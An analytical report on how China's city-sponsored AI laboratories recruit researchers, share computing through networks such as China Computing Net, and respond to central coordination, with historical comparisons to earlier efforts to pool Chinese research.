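Of the eight, three came from Chinese universities, two from companies and one from abroad. The other two, Tang and Zhou, worked both at a university and at a company they had founded. None came from another of the five laboratories, and four already worked in the city where they were hired.

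Zhou's move from Beijing to Shanghai is the best example of one sponsoring city gaining a researcher from another. He had spent many years at IBM before running AI research at the online retailer JD.com, and was teaching at Tsinghua when Shanghai needed a successor to Tang, who died in December 2023. Gao also went from Beijing to lead a laboratory in Shenzhen, but kept his position at Peking University.

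Zhu Songchun's return to China involved several employers in Beijing. He took a chair at Peking University in the year he founded BIGAI, according to his university staff profile, *Song-Chun Zhu*, and he holds another at Tsinghua. *'I have to do it'* (Thao and Ngo, 2025) says he went back for stronger support. A company would find it hard to match two university chairs and an institute built around one scientist's ideas, and a city without Beijing's universities would probably find it harder.

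Harry Shum has taken roles in Beijing, Shenzhen and Hong Kong since leaving Microsoft in early 2020, so his recruitment is hard to credit to any one city. In Beijing, he became a professor at Tsinghua and chaired an academic committee at Peking University's AI institute. He founded the International Digital Economy Academy in Shenzhen later in 2020, and in 2023 he became chairman of the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

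### The researchers who left BAAI

Several of China's best-known AI founders were Tsinghua researchers who worked with BAAI on its Wudao models. Tang Jie, who led the project, was one of the people behind Zhipu, which his group set up in 2019, well before Wudao. Liu Zhiyuan helped to found ModelBest in 2022, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI the next year. BAAI has a reputation for losing people to start-ups mainly because of these founders, but it is misleading to describe all of them as leaving BAAI.

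Cao Yue joined BAAI from Microsoft's Beijing research lab to lead its computer vision work. He left in 2023 for a start-up called Light Years Beyond and later founded Sand AI, a video-generation company. Wang He, by contrast, ran BAAI's embodied AI centre while he was an assistant professor at Peking University and a founder of the robot company Galbot.

All these companies started in Beijing. The academy may have lost much of the team behind its most famous model, but its sponsor gained several of the country's leading AI companies, along with their jobs and tax revenue. A city government that cares about its local economy has little reason to stop such departures and may even count them as a success, although a laboratory director who has to replace the team would see them differently.

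### Do cities take researchers from one another?

Regional poaching is a problem in Chinese universities. In 2017 the Ministry of Education discouraged universities in the east from recruiting senior academics from those in the centre, west and north-east, which suggests that such moves were not rare. However, all the sponsors of the five laboratories are in the east, so this policy did not protect them from poaching by one another.

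There is little evidence that the laboratories poach researchers from one another. Qiao Yu, a computer-vision scientist, is one of the clearer cases of a researcher moving between regions. He built his career at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen before becoming one of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's leading scientists. But he continued to list both institutions on papers for some time, and the Shenzhen institute belongs to a national academy, though it also works closely with the city.

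The sample of eight directors leaves out engineers and junior researchers, who change jobs without any announcement, so it does not rule out that staff move between the laboratories. A test would need to track the affiliations on several years of papers and separate real moves from second appointments. The directors' known careers do suggest that sponsors have looked for leaders in universities, companies and foreign institutions before looking in each other's laboratories.

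Joint appointments probably make the competition less bitter. If Beijing keeps a professor's teaching and students while Shenzhen hires the same person to direct a laboratory, both can report a success. The demands on the researcher's time may be considerable, since someone with a university chair, a laboratory to run and a start-up cannot give full attention to all three. Official counts of talent can also include that person three times.

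### Competition from companies

Companies were probably the stronger competitor for younger AI researchers in 2025 and 2026. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised research jobs paying up to 1.54 million yuan a year (fourteen payments of 110,000 yuan). That is nearly five times the annual subsidy in the lowest Peacock grade, although a laboratory would pay a salary on top of the subsidy. Companies also recruited prominent researchers from abroad, whom the laboratories would presumably have liked to hire. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025, and that December Tencent named Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

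The first six doctoral graduates of the Shanghai Innovation Institute could choose between companies and laboratories when they finished in June 2026. Chu (2026), in *传奇开篇！上海创智学院首届博士生毕业*, reports that two were going to universities, one to a leading Shanghai laboratory and one to an embodied AI start-up. Another, Zhao Ziyu, who works on adapting large language models more efficiently, had five or six offers from leading AI companies. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but Zhao's field is where companies and laboratories most directly want the same skills.

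Senior people have also left companies to lead state laboratories, as Wang Jian and Wang Zhongyuan did. Someone who has already built a successful business may care less about salary than about a national role or a longer research programme. The laboratories can also appeal to researchers who want to work on subjects with no obvious product, such as BIGAI's approach to AGI, or who dislike company deadlines.

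City governments support both sides of this competition. Fan reports that Shanghai planned to issue 1 billion yuan in vouchers covering 30 to 100 per cent of the cost of computing power, AI models and data. Companies in one of the city's AI zones can also get free offices and housing for staff. A city-backed centre for large models in Xuhui, where the Shanghai Innovation Institute is also based, has attracted more than 500 companies. One of them, Infinigence AI, grew from seven employees to over 200 in two years. Its chief executive, Xia Lixue, gave more credit to having engineers, suppliers and computing power nearby than to individual subsidies.

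Dai Guohao, a co-founder of Infinigence, also leads a chip project at the institute. The institute also helps its teachers and students start companies. By July 2026 they had founded 26, which Xinhua valued at more than 4 billion yuan in total. Jin reports that students founded 17 of them. Cai Panpan told Jin that she preferred her students to wait until their research was mature before starting a company.

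## How the central government coordinates the laboratories

Cities and provinces hire the researchers and pay many of the bills, but the central government can influence the laboratories without taking them over. Some of its tools are binding, while others are only incentives for the laboratories and their sponsors to cooperate, which a rich city can decline.

### The tools short of a merger

| Tool | What the central government can order | What it can only encourage |
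|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Which research tasks are strategic, and how the national laboratories are laid out | Everyday cooperation between laboratories |
| National plans | Binding targets for ministries and provinces | Most research goals, which are not binding |
| Major projects | Results and deadlines, once a laboratory has accepted the work | Applications from the best teams |
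| Designation of laboratories | National rank and a national mission | Generous local matching funds |
| Approval of facilities | The site and design of facilities it approves or funds | What cities and companies build with their own money |

The Party leadership created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, during a wider reorganisation of Party and state bodies. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, heads it, and the science ministry serves as its office. Under the reorganisation plan, the commission decides on strategic research tasks and major projects, and plans the layout of the national laboratories. The Party previously had a separate leading group for the laboratories. Since the commission is a Party body, ministers and provincial Party secretaries have to follow its decisions, and a city would find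 it very hard to refuse an order to hand over a laboratory.

The commission publishes little about its work, so observers have to guess its priorities from who receives national projects and where its leaders go. For example, MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* interprets a visit by Ding to Peng Cheng as a sign of the laboratory's growing importance.

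The same reorganisation also moved planning for high-technology industry from the science ministry to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and created the National Data Administration, which now leads on computing networks. A laboratory that trains models on a large cluster may therefore deal with several central bodies, each with its own programme.

National plans bind local governments less than their tone suggests. China's five-year plans separate binding targets, such as cuts in carbon emissions per unit of output, from "expected" ones. Growth in R&D spending was only an expected target in the 2021–2025 plan. Local officials probably use the plans more as permission than as instructions, since a mayor who wants an AI laboratory or a computing centre can nearly always find a national goal that the project serves.

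Major projects are more precise because the laboratory agrees to deliver specific results by a set date, but the ministry in charge needs good teams to want the work. In February 2025, MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* listed 22 computing technologies to advance by 2026 and invited companies and research institutes to apply for subsidies and other support. Participation was voluntary, though national laboratories presumably have less choice, since they owe their rank to a national mission.

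A central government designation can attract a great deal of money from others. The central government approved Qingyang, a city in the poor north-western province of Gansu, as a national computing hub in 2021, before it had any large server halls. By the end of 2025 Qingyang had more than 110,000 petaflops of computing capacity, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Laboratories respond to titles too, as the provinces' pursuit of national laboratories and branch bases showed. The central government has also used its power to grant titles to reorganise the older key laboratories.

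The central government's orders are strongest when it attaches them to public money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the central authorities had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. The central government could attach similar conditions to a laboratory's national projects, such as a duty to share data or computing time, without changing who owns the laboratory.

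### The 2025 warnings about duplicated investment

Central officials had worried about duplicated computing centres for some time. By March 2023, more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres. MERICS reported that Liu Liehong, the first head of the National Data Administration, later urged local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction.

At a Party conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that officials always proposed the same few kinds of projects: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop its industry in those directions. He also wanted officials to answer for the debts they ran up, as well as for growth and new projects.

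Milder guidance followed in August. Huanqiu reported that Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister at MIIT, said the ministry would guide localities to place AI computing facilities sensibly. A few days later Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, told reporters that China would avoid disorderly competition in AI and everyone rushing into the same fields, and that regions should build on their own strengths. By November more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoid robots, and the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, warned of a flood of near-identical products.

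All these officials were talking about industrial projects, and none singled out the state AI laboratories. Their advice may even have helped the five laboratories' sponsors, because Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou can all show that AI is one of their strengths, while a poorer province with a new AI laboratory would find that harder to show. Xi had urged Shanghai to lead in AI only three months before his complaint.

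### What changed afterwards

China kept building AI computing capacity, which rose 177 per cent from 788 exaflops in June 2025 to 2,185 a year later, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

The central government has tried to control where computing infrastructure is built and to find out how much it is used. In their October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, quoted by Huanqiu, Party leaders still wanted new infrastructure built moderately ahead of demand, but they also asked for "intensive and efficient" use of it. The final plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a national integrated computing network, orderly construction under an overall layout, and better monitoring and scheduling. In April 2026 the Politburo listed the computing network as one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside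 those for water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics.

Some evidence suggests that the central government's steering works. People's Daily reported that by the end of March 2026 the eight national hubs held more than 80 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity. Those hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so the concentration has not taken computing away from the laboratories' home regions. Eastern China still had 55.9 per cent of the national total in June 2026, according to *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026), a notice for a conference that Peng Cheng co-hosted.

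Local governments have kept setting targets much as before. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), issued in June, sets a goal of 100 exaflops of schedulable capacity by 2027, partly using machines in Xinjiang. Lin Yi, who runs Shenzhen's AI industry office, told a conference in October that the city would pass 150 exaflops by 2030, according to Xinhua. Both cities belong to national hubs, so they are not defying the central government by setting these targets.

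Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) presents Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, as a site for an AI computing centre and an example of regions playing to their different strengths, here cool weather and cheap hydropower. Almost any city could find some such strength, so the advice to specialise may not stop many projects.

Some of the new capacity is in the wrong place or the wrong form. Only 71.4 per cent of racks in China's data centres held equipment in June 2026. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that many supercomputing and AI centres had idle machines because their hardware and software did not suit potential users. Yet Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025, below its target, because it could not buy enough AI chips. The best argument for connecting the centres is that some machines are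 idle while AI chips are in short supply.

### How China Computing Net works

Computing power is probably the easiest thing for rival laboratories to share, since a machine can serve several users without changing owners. Peng Cheng Laboratory announced a research plan for China Computing Net (中国算力网, or C²NET) in May 2022 and opened the network's first phase that June. The network connected Cloud Brain, its main node, with more than 20 public AI computing centres. Huawei worked on the project with the laboratory, and the science ministry supported the early planning.

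The plan, in the words of the abstract of *China Computing NET*, is to manage scattered machines of different kinds together and schedule them on demand. In outline, a job goes through four steps:

1. Each centre reports what chips it has and how busy they are.
2. A user submits a program and its data, with a budget and a deadline.
3. Scheduling software picks a centre with suitable chips and free time.
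4. The program and data travel to that centre, which runs the job and returns the result.

The network therefore moves data and tasks, while the machines stay where they are and still belong to the cities, companies and institutions that bought them. Shenzhen, for example, is paying to build Cloud Brain III. Owners can presumably decide how much capacity to offer outsiders, and a centre busy with its own users' work has little reason to offer any.

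Gao Wen, Peng Cheng's director, compares the result to electricity, which people buy without caring where it comes from. The comparison works well for jobs that fit inside one centre, such as a weather forecast or a run of drug simulations, but much less well for training a large model.

### Why connected centres are not one training cluster

A large model is too big for one chip, so engineers often split each of its layers across several. The chips must combine their partial results before starting the next layer. The usual method takes about four exchanges per layer for each pass forward and back through the model, so a model with 100 layers needs about 400. These exchanges are quick when the chips sit side by side. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Huawei showed a machine in which 1,024 chips work like a single computer (Yang, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*).

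A signal can take up to 20 milliseconds to travel between China's national hubs, according to Huanqiu. At that delay, four hundred exchanges would add eight seconds to every pass, plus the time needed to send the data. This makes it impractical to split a model layer between Shenzhen and Gansu.

Distant sites can do better if each keeps a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and combines its changes with the others' from time to time. Suppose that a training step takes $T$ seconds, the sites combine their changes every $H$ steps, and they must send $S$ bits over a link that carries $B$ bits a second. If computing stops while the data moves, the share of time that the chips spend working is

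$$E = \frac{HT}{HT + S/B}$$

For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, $S$ is 1,600 gigabits, which a fast 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry in four seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds, two sites that combine their changes after every step would spend about 71 per cent of their time computing. Combining every twenty steps would raise that to 98 per cent, but the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that eight groups of chips could combine their work every 500 steps with little or no loss in quality, but they used models of at most 400 million parameters.

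Liu Yunjie, the chief scientist of Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wants to join China's computing centres into one giant machine to make up for the country's weaker chips. In *发展中国的“算力高铁”* (2026), he calls this a "high-speed railway" for computing and reports a test in which training across 2,000 kilometres was 98 per cent as efficient as training in one cluster. He says the ordinary internet will not do because a traditional network's transfer efficiency falls by half once it loses more than 0.5 per cent of its data packets, and almost to nothing above 1 per cent.

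The 98 per cent figure is believable for a few well-connected sites, but its significance depends on how many chips each site had. China Computing Net would also have to handle different makes of chip and owners who have their own customers. If all the sites must finish a step before any can go on, the slowest one delays the rest. For a single very large training run, it is still simpler to put the chips in one building. The supercomputing company Sugon did this in Zhengzhou, where it installed 60,000 AI processors for scientific work, according to the Henan provincial government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). That cluster is also part of a wider network.

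### Capacity and use

The clearest figure for China Computing Net itself dates from June 2022, when its centres had a combined 2,300 petaflops. If Cloud Brain II provided its full 1,000 petaflops, the other centres averaged well under 100 each, so most of them could not have trained a leading model alone even then.

Cloud Brain III's first 10,000 petaflops, all on Chinese chips, went into trial operation in October 2026, and it is to be one of the network's core nodes, as reported in 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). Those 10,000 petaflops are over four times the capacity of the whole network at its launch, but less than half a per cent of the national total in June.

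Peng Cheng Laboratory hosts a test platform for the national integrated network, which by June 2026 was monitoring 1.37 million petaflops, or about 72 per cent of China's AI computing capacity. Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on the network's ecosystem, called the monitoring system the "eyes" of the network. Monitoring a machine does not give the laboratory a right to use it, even when it is idle. Zhang Huawei, who manages a scheduling platform at China Mobile, told People's Daily that the country still had to decide whether it needed a single scheduling authority and how to share the benefits.

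Some people in the industry do not want such an authority. Fang Lei, an executive at a computing company, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that users should decide how to combine machines from different providers, because they care most about the cost. He thought the state should supply the fast connections and leave the rest to competition. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, was more cautious about the whole idea. He said a computing network was far more than chips, because someone had to match each kind of work with the right machines and keep them close enough to the data.

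Evidence of use is better for other networks than for China Computing Net. The science ministry has promoted a separate national supercomputing internet, which had served over a million users and run 196 million jobs by the end of 2025. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* describes it as linking more than 30 centres and running an AI agent that plans simulations, finds the computing power for them and writes up the results. MIIT has its own China computing power platform, with more than 10,000 business users and 2,000 products on offer, which is also meant to monitor machines across the country.

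At least three national efforts aim to end the fragmentation of Chinese computing, and they overlap. In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, found that China Computing Net, the supercomputing internet, the telecom companies' networks and various local platforms had produced separate networks for particular industries and regions. CAICT was proposing its own architecture at the time, so it had an interest in finding the others incomplete. Even so, the ministries and state companies have in this case duplicated each other's work at least as much as the cities have.

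### Cooperation between laboratories with different sponsors

The laboratories do work together across provincial borders when cooperation demands little of them. On 16 April 2024, a provincial robotics society, a finance company owned by Guangdong province, and Peng Cheng founded an alliance. Its members included BAAI, Zhejiang Lab, laboratories in Nanjing and the north-east, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

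The alliance was formed for investment, Newsgd reported, with the aim of turning research into companies. Five funds worth nearly 3 billion yuan signed contracts on the same day, including a first phase of 1 billion yuan for a Peng Cheng venture fund. Investors also signed deals with several AI companies, among them Beijing's Galbot. The alliance let Guangdong invest in good ideas from other regions' laboratories and perhaps attract the companies later. BAAI and Zhejiang Lab gained access to investors and gave up no control over their research, so the alliance was not an early version of a merged laboratory.

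Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI in late 2023. China's central government could have chosen a single body to do the same job, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from late 2024, found no such institute in China and several bodies that did parts of the work. CAICT tested companies' models, the Shanghai AI Laboratory built safety tests and an evaluation platform, and BAAI brought Chinese and foreign scientists together to discuss extreme risks. The survey described Peng Cheng as a less suitable partner for foreigners because of its military links.

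In February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) more accurately describes it as a research network. Its members include BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua University. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did little testing of its own.

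A network spared the central government from choosing between Beijing and Shanghai, and it let each member keep its staff and its sponsor. It may also have been the quickest way to have something to present in Paris. A city gives up almost nothing when its laboratory shares a name abroad, so the network is weak evidence that the laboratories would pool their budgets or computers.

Standards require a little more of the participants, since a company may have to change its products to meet them. In July 2023 the Shanghai AI Laboratory took the lead in drafting national standards for large models, with Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and three other companies. Zhejiang Lab has a similar role for intelligent computing. *算力网系列白皮书之《超节点定义与实践白皮书》发布* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) reports that Peng Cheng and an industry alliance published a common definition of the "supernode" in July 2026, after consulting more than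 30 universities, institutes and companies. A supernode is a group of tightly linked chips like Huawei's. The three laboratories have different sponsors and different national roles. This division of labour achieves some of what a merger might, and the sponsors can be proud of it.

### Evidence of a plan to combine the laboratories

AGI has become more prominent in Chinese policy. The Politburo discussed it explicitly in April 2023, and Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that it is now a top-priority goal of the Party's increasingly centralised planning. He relies heavily on the "AI+" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025, but the passages he quotes concern AI agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and a government could want all of these without aiming at AGI. A month before that plan, the consultancy Sinolytics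 held in *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) that China had not officially made AGI a national goal. The disagreement is partly about wording, because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

Johnson makes the stronger case for a state-directed AGI effort, but even he describes state institutions, elite laboratories and companies working separately towards common goals, and he reports no plan to merge the laboratories. He names several bodies devoted to AGI or general-purpose AI, such as BIGAI and a software centre that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024, but does not describe any of them as having authority over the other laboratories. He expects new national programmes for large models in the medium term.

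Some Chinese scientists have asked for resources to be more concentrated. In 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a delegate to China's top political advisory body, complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to coordinate resources and form special teams in the manner of "two bombs, one satellite", a comparison Zhu Songchun also used for BIGAI. The central government could do this through a major project without changing who owns the laboratories.

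Events in 2026 suggest that coordination will continue. In February, Shenzhen committed to building up Peng Cheng for another five years, and by October the first part of Cloud Brain III was running. Officials were still working out who should schedule the national computing network, a much smaller question than who should own the laboratories. Leaders may still be discussing a merger in private. The central government never published a full list of its national laboratories, so it could well prepare a merger without announcing it.

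## Earlier attempts to pool Chinese research

China has tried several times to bring scattered researchers and equipment together. The central government has usually done this by reassigning money, titles or tasks. It has rarely moved whole institutions, and the main examples of such moves date from the Mao era.

| Case | Who held the people and equipment | What moved | Who paid | What local sponsors kept |
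|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and satellite programmes | Ministries, the military, the Academy of Sciences | People and tasks, by order | Central government | Very little |
| Hefei quantum laboratory | A university under the Academy of Sciences | Mainly a national title and new money | Central government, Anhui, Shanghai | Sites, local institutes, companies |
| Alibaba's and Baidu's quantum laboratories | The companies | Equipment; few details on staff | The companies, then the recipients | Equipment that went to institutions in the same cities |
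| State key laboratories | Universities, institutes, companies | Titles, central support, research goals | Central government, hosts, some local governments | Nearly everything |
| Semiconductors | Companies | Investment money | National fund, cities, banks | Shares in local plants |

### The nuclear and satellite programmes

The "two bombs, one satellite" programme is the closest China has come to putting a whole field of research under one command. *Strategic thoughts on reconstruction of state key laboratories under new nationwide system* (Sun, 2022) describes how it worked. In 1962 China set up a fifteen-member committee under the premier, Zhou Enlai, outside the ordinary ministries. The committee decided whether and how to attempt each task, and was responsible for the result. A few state bodies, such as the Academy of Sciences and the nuclear and missile design institutes, did the work,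 and the state moved people by administrative order to where the committee needed them.

The programme achieved its main goals. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) notes that only a few projects received major funding and that the threat of war made such efforts easy to justify. Even then, the leadership faced a fragmented bureaucracy, and China produced few of the weapons it had designed. Sun thinks the system also allocated resources badly and cut research off from the economy.

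The success of the bomb and satellite programs depended most on a degree of state control over scientists that no longer exists. The state employed nearly all scientists, assigned their jobs and controlled their housing and food rations, so a physicist sent to the weapons base in Qinghai could hardly resign and join a company. Scientists can now join companies or move abroad. The programs also had an unusually clear goal, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already shown that the bombs and satellites would work.

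Other conditions have partly returned. Cheung sees the Party commission that now oversees science as a step back towards the Cold War system, and writes that China's current model is based on the assumption that the country is permanently losing access to Western science and technology. But he describes the "new whole-of-nation system" as more competitive than the old one, because it involves teams from many industries and gets some of its money from the market. The Chang'e 4 Moon mission, for example, accepted research bids from outside the aerospace industry. Sun, who supports the new system, doubts that it suits basic research at all.

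### A national quantum laboratory in Hefei

Quantum research uses the behaviour of very small systems, such as single particles of light, for computing, secure communication and precise measurement. It resembles AI more closely than the weapons programmes do because universities, cities and private companies all have their own laboratories.

Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, had a long head start in quantum research. CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* dates central funding for the field to 2001, when the Academy of Sciences set up a key laboratory there. In 2008 the physicist Pan Jianwei returned from Europe to the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei and built up a large research group. PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Ambition* reports that the Academy formally established a quantum institute in the city within months of a visit by Xi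 Jinping in 2016, and that the central planning agency and the science ministry approved a national science centre there in January 2017. The institute was designed to be a national laboratory in all but name, and the science centre had quantum research at its core.

The central government therefore put the laboratory where the strongest group already worked, and few people had to move. It also did not have to take the group from a local owner, because USTC belongs to the Academy of Sciences, a central institution. Anhui gained a national laboratory without losing anything, so it had every reason to welcome the decision.

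The cost is very uncertain. Lin and Singer give the widely quoted figure of 10 billion dollars in *China is opening a new quantum research supercenter*. TechNode (2018) mentions reports that this money came from the local government in 2017, but that would have been roughly a quarter of Anhui's budget revenue that year, which is hard to believe. The figure may come from confusion with a provincial investment fund for quantum companies, which had a target of 10 billion *yuan*. TechNode also cites an unnamed person at the university, who said that Anhui and Shanghai had provided about 1 billion yuan and that the state would invest more than 100 billion over the long term. The 1 billion is plausible for a new campus, but no timetable or official document supports the larger sum.

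Shanghai paid for a laboratory in another province. USTC has a campus in Shanghai where Pan's group does some of its work, so the city was probably paying for a share of the programme. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reports two unnamed branch bases in the city, and Hefei's laboratory very likely runs one of them.

The laboratory also has branches in Shenzhen and Jinan, the capital of Shandong. Researchers there often sign papers with two affiliations, one for the Hefei branch and one for a quantum institute that the city supports. The national laboratory gains a team without moving it, and the city keeps its institute and gets a national title. Some of the research needed several sites anyway. For example, the quantum communication line that opened in 2017 ran between Beijing and Shanghai through Jinan and Hefei.

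The scientific results are impressive but hard to credit to pooling. China launched Micius, the first satellite for quantum communication experiments, in August 2016. Work on it and on the Beijing–Shanghai line had begun years before the central government chose Hefei for its laboratory. Pan's group has since built several of the world's most advanced quantum computers. Hefei is good evidence that the central government can turn one strong group into a national centre, but much weaker evidence about whether it could combine several groups with different owners.

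### The separate academy in Beijing

Beijing's city government founded the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences (BAQIS) in December 2017, eleven months after the central government approved the science centre in Hefei. Its partners included Tsinghua and Peking universities and the Academy of Sciences, so the Academy of Sciences was backing institutes in both cities.

The two institutes overlap in research and some staff. Like Pan's group, BAQIS develops quantum processors from superconducting circuits. It has offered outside users access to its machines through a cloud service built with Tsinghua and an institute of the Academy of Sciences. Some BAQIS scientists also list Hefei National Laboratory as an affiliation.

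There is no public sign that anyone tried to close BAQIS or merge it into the national laboratory in Hefei, so its survival does not show that Beijing's city government prevailed over the central government. The central government may have wanted a second team working on superconducting processors, since nobody yet knew how best to build a quantum computer. It may equally have seen no reason to interfere with something the city was paying for. Either way, other cities did not have to leave the field once a national laboratory had been chosen.

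Cities have continued to compete for quantum companies. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Quantum Computing Industry Innovation Center Established* (2025) announced a new centre in August, along with a consortium for combining quantum technology with AI. A month later, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai bets big on quantum AI with new alliances* (2025) announced a similar initiative with twelve institutions and companies, and a second consortium for quantum equipment. According to Quantum Computing Report's *Shanghai expands quantum foothold with Xuhui cultivation zone*, Shanghai has set aside 100 million yuan for research platforms and offers individual companies up to 20 million. The same article reports that Hefei has more than 90 quantum companies, about a third of the national total. Anhui has clearly benefited from the laboratory, and the other cities want similar benefits.

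### What happened to Alibaba's and Baidu's laboratories

Two private companies gave or promised their quantum laboratories to public institutions. Alibaba gave its laboratory to Zhejiang University in November 2023, and Baidu announced in January 2024 that it would donate its own to BAQIS.

Alibaba's laboratory had been partly public from the start. The company's cloud business founded it with the Academy of Sciences in 2015. Under the original terms, according to ChinaFile, most of Alibaba's money was for hiring scientists, while the Academy's would pay for equipment and running costs. The Academy would own the intellectual property, and Alibaba had the first right to buy it. Alibaba later brought the laboratory into Damo Academy, its research arm, and recruited the quantum scientist Shi Yaoyun from the University of Michigan to work there.

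In 2023 Alibaba's Damo Academy gave Zhejiang University its quantum laboratory and whatever equipment could be moved, which other universities and institutes would also be able to use (Zhang, 2023, *Alibaba's Damo Academy Hands Quantum Lab to Zhejiang University*). The more than 30 staff affected did not transfer automatically. TechNode's *Alibaba donates its quantum lab to Zhejiang University* (2023) reported that those who wanted to join the university would go through open recruitment, in which both sides had to agree.

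Less is known about Baidu's donation. The company had presented a quantum computer with ten qubits, the basic units of quantum information, in 2022, and later developed a 36-qubit chip. Baidu and BAQIS had already launched an alliance for quantum patents and other intellectual property in March 2023, according to Physics World. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu would hand over its quantum institute and experimental equipment, but that the two sides were still discussing the details. Quantum Computing Report could not establish whether the researchers would move as well.

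No source shows that the state ordered these transfers, though the timing and the public recipients make it a natural suspicion. Data Center Dynamics' *Alibaba and Baidu close quantum research labs* notes that neither company publicly gave a reason for closing its laboratory. Press reports repeated on the city's website (Hangzhou Municipal Government, 2023) blamed budget and profitability problems at Alibaba. South China Morning Post's *Alibaba donates its quantum lab to local university* linked the donation to a shift of resources into AI, though Alibaba owns that newspaper. Cost is a sufficient explanation, because quantum computers were years from making money and both companies were spending heavily to compete in large language models.

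Alibaba donated its quantum equipment to a university in its home city of Hangzhou, and Baidu donated its own to an institute in Beijing that the city supports. These destinations are also evidence against a central plan to pool quantum research, since a government trying to concentrate the field would presumably have sent the equipment to Hefei. The donations put more of the field under public control but left it as scattered as before.

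They also show why an institution can lose much of its value in a transfer. Quantum experiments depend on people who know how a particular machine behaves, and a university that receives the machine without those people may need a long time to get it working well. Unlike the scientists of the 1960s, Alibaba's staff could look for jobs anywhere.

### The reorganisation of state key laboratories

The central government's largest recent attempt to reorganise research concerned the state key laboratories, a category it created in 1984. They work inside a university, research institute or company, and most have between ten and a few hundred staff. A host usually applies with a laboratory it already runs. Successful hosts get a title and steady central funding, subject to a review every five years.

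Sun counted 522 of these laboratories at the end of 2020, while MERICS gave an official figure of 533. The *2016 Annual Report on State Key Laboratories* from China's Ministry of Science and Technology lists only 254, but it seems to leave out those in companies and those the ministry shared with provinces, which account for most of the difference.

By 2017 the central government thought its research bases overlapped. That August, the science ministry and two other central departments promised in a plan to reorganise them by 2020 and avoid building duplicates. Yet in 2018 the government announced a target of 700 state key laboratories by 2020, which it missed. Ordinary reviews were not going to reduce the number much either. In 2016 the ministry evaluated 75 laboratories in biology and medicine, failed one and told eight to improve.

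The reorganisation that began in earnest in 2022 was more demanding, because laboratories had to show how they served national needs. Some would lose central support, and the rest would become "national key laboratories" (全国重点实验室), a name easily confused with the much larger national laboratories. Sun, who directed a state key laboratory, argued that the old laboratories were too small and too closely tied to academic disciplines. Some consisted of pieces of several university departments, and others were a single department under a second name. He wanted each new laboratory to take responsibility for one national problem for ten to fifteen years, after which it might have to close or regroup even if it had done well.

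The science ministry does not appear to have published a total for the new system, so nobody outside the government can say how many laboratories disappeared. The regional figures suggest a modest reshuffle. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reported that the city's number rose and remained the second highest in the country. Hong Kong went from 16 laboratories, according to South China Morning Post's *China's plan to boost innovation*, to 15. The Hong Kong Government said that 12 of the 15 grew out of old laboratories and three were new, which implies that up to four of the old ones lost their place.

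Hong Kong also shows how much influence a title can bring, since the ministry changed the purpose of laboratories there without employing their scientists or owning their buildings. The laboratories belong to local universities, and the city started its own reorganisation in late 2023, after the ministry's. The Quantum Insider's *China Refocuses Hong Kong Labs on Quantum and National Priorities* (2025) reports that underperforming laboratories closed and others were renamed, with quantum research now prominent. RTHK's *State labs 'must better align with strategic needs'* (2025) adds that each of the 15 can receive up to HK$20 million (about US$2.6 million) a year. The city government has asked them for work plans and financial reports to check that the money is well spent.

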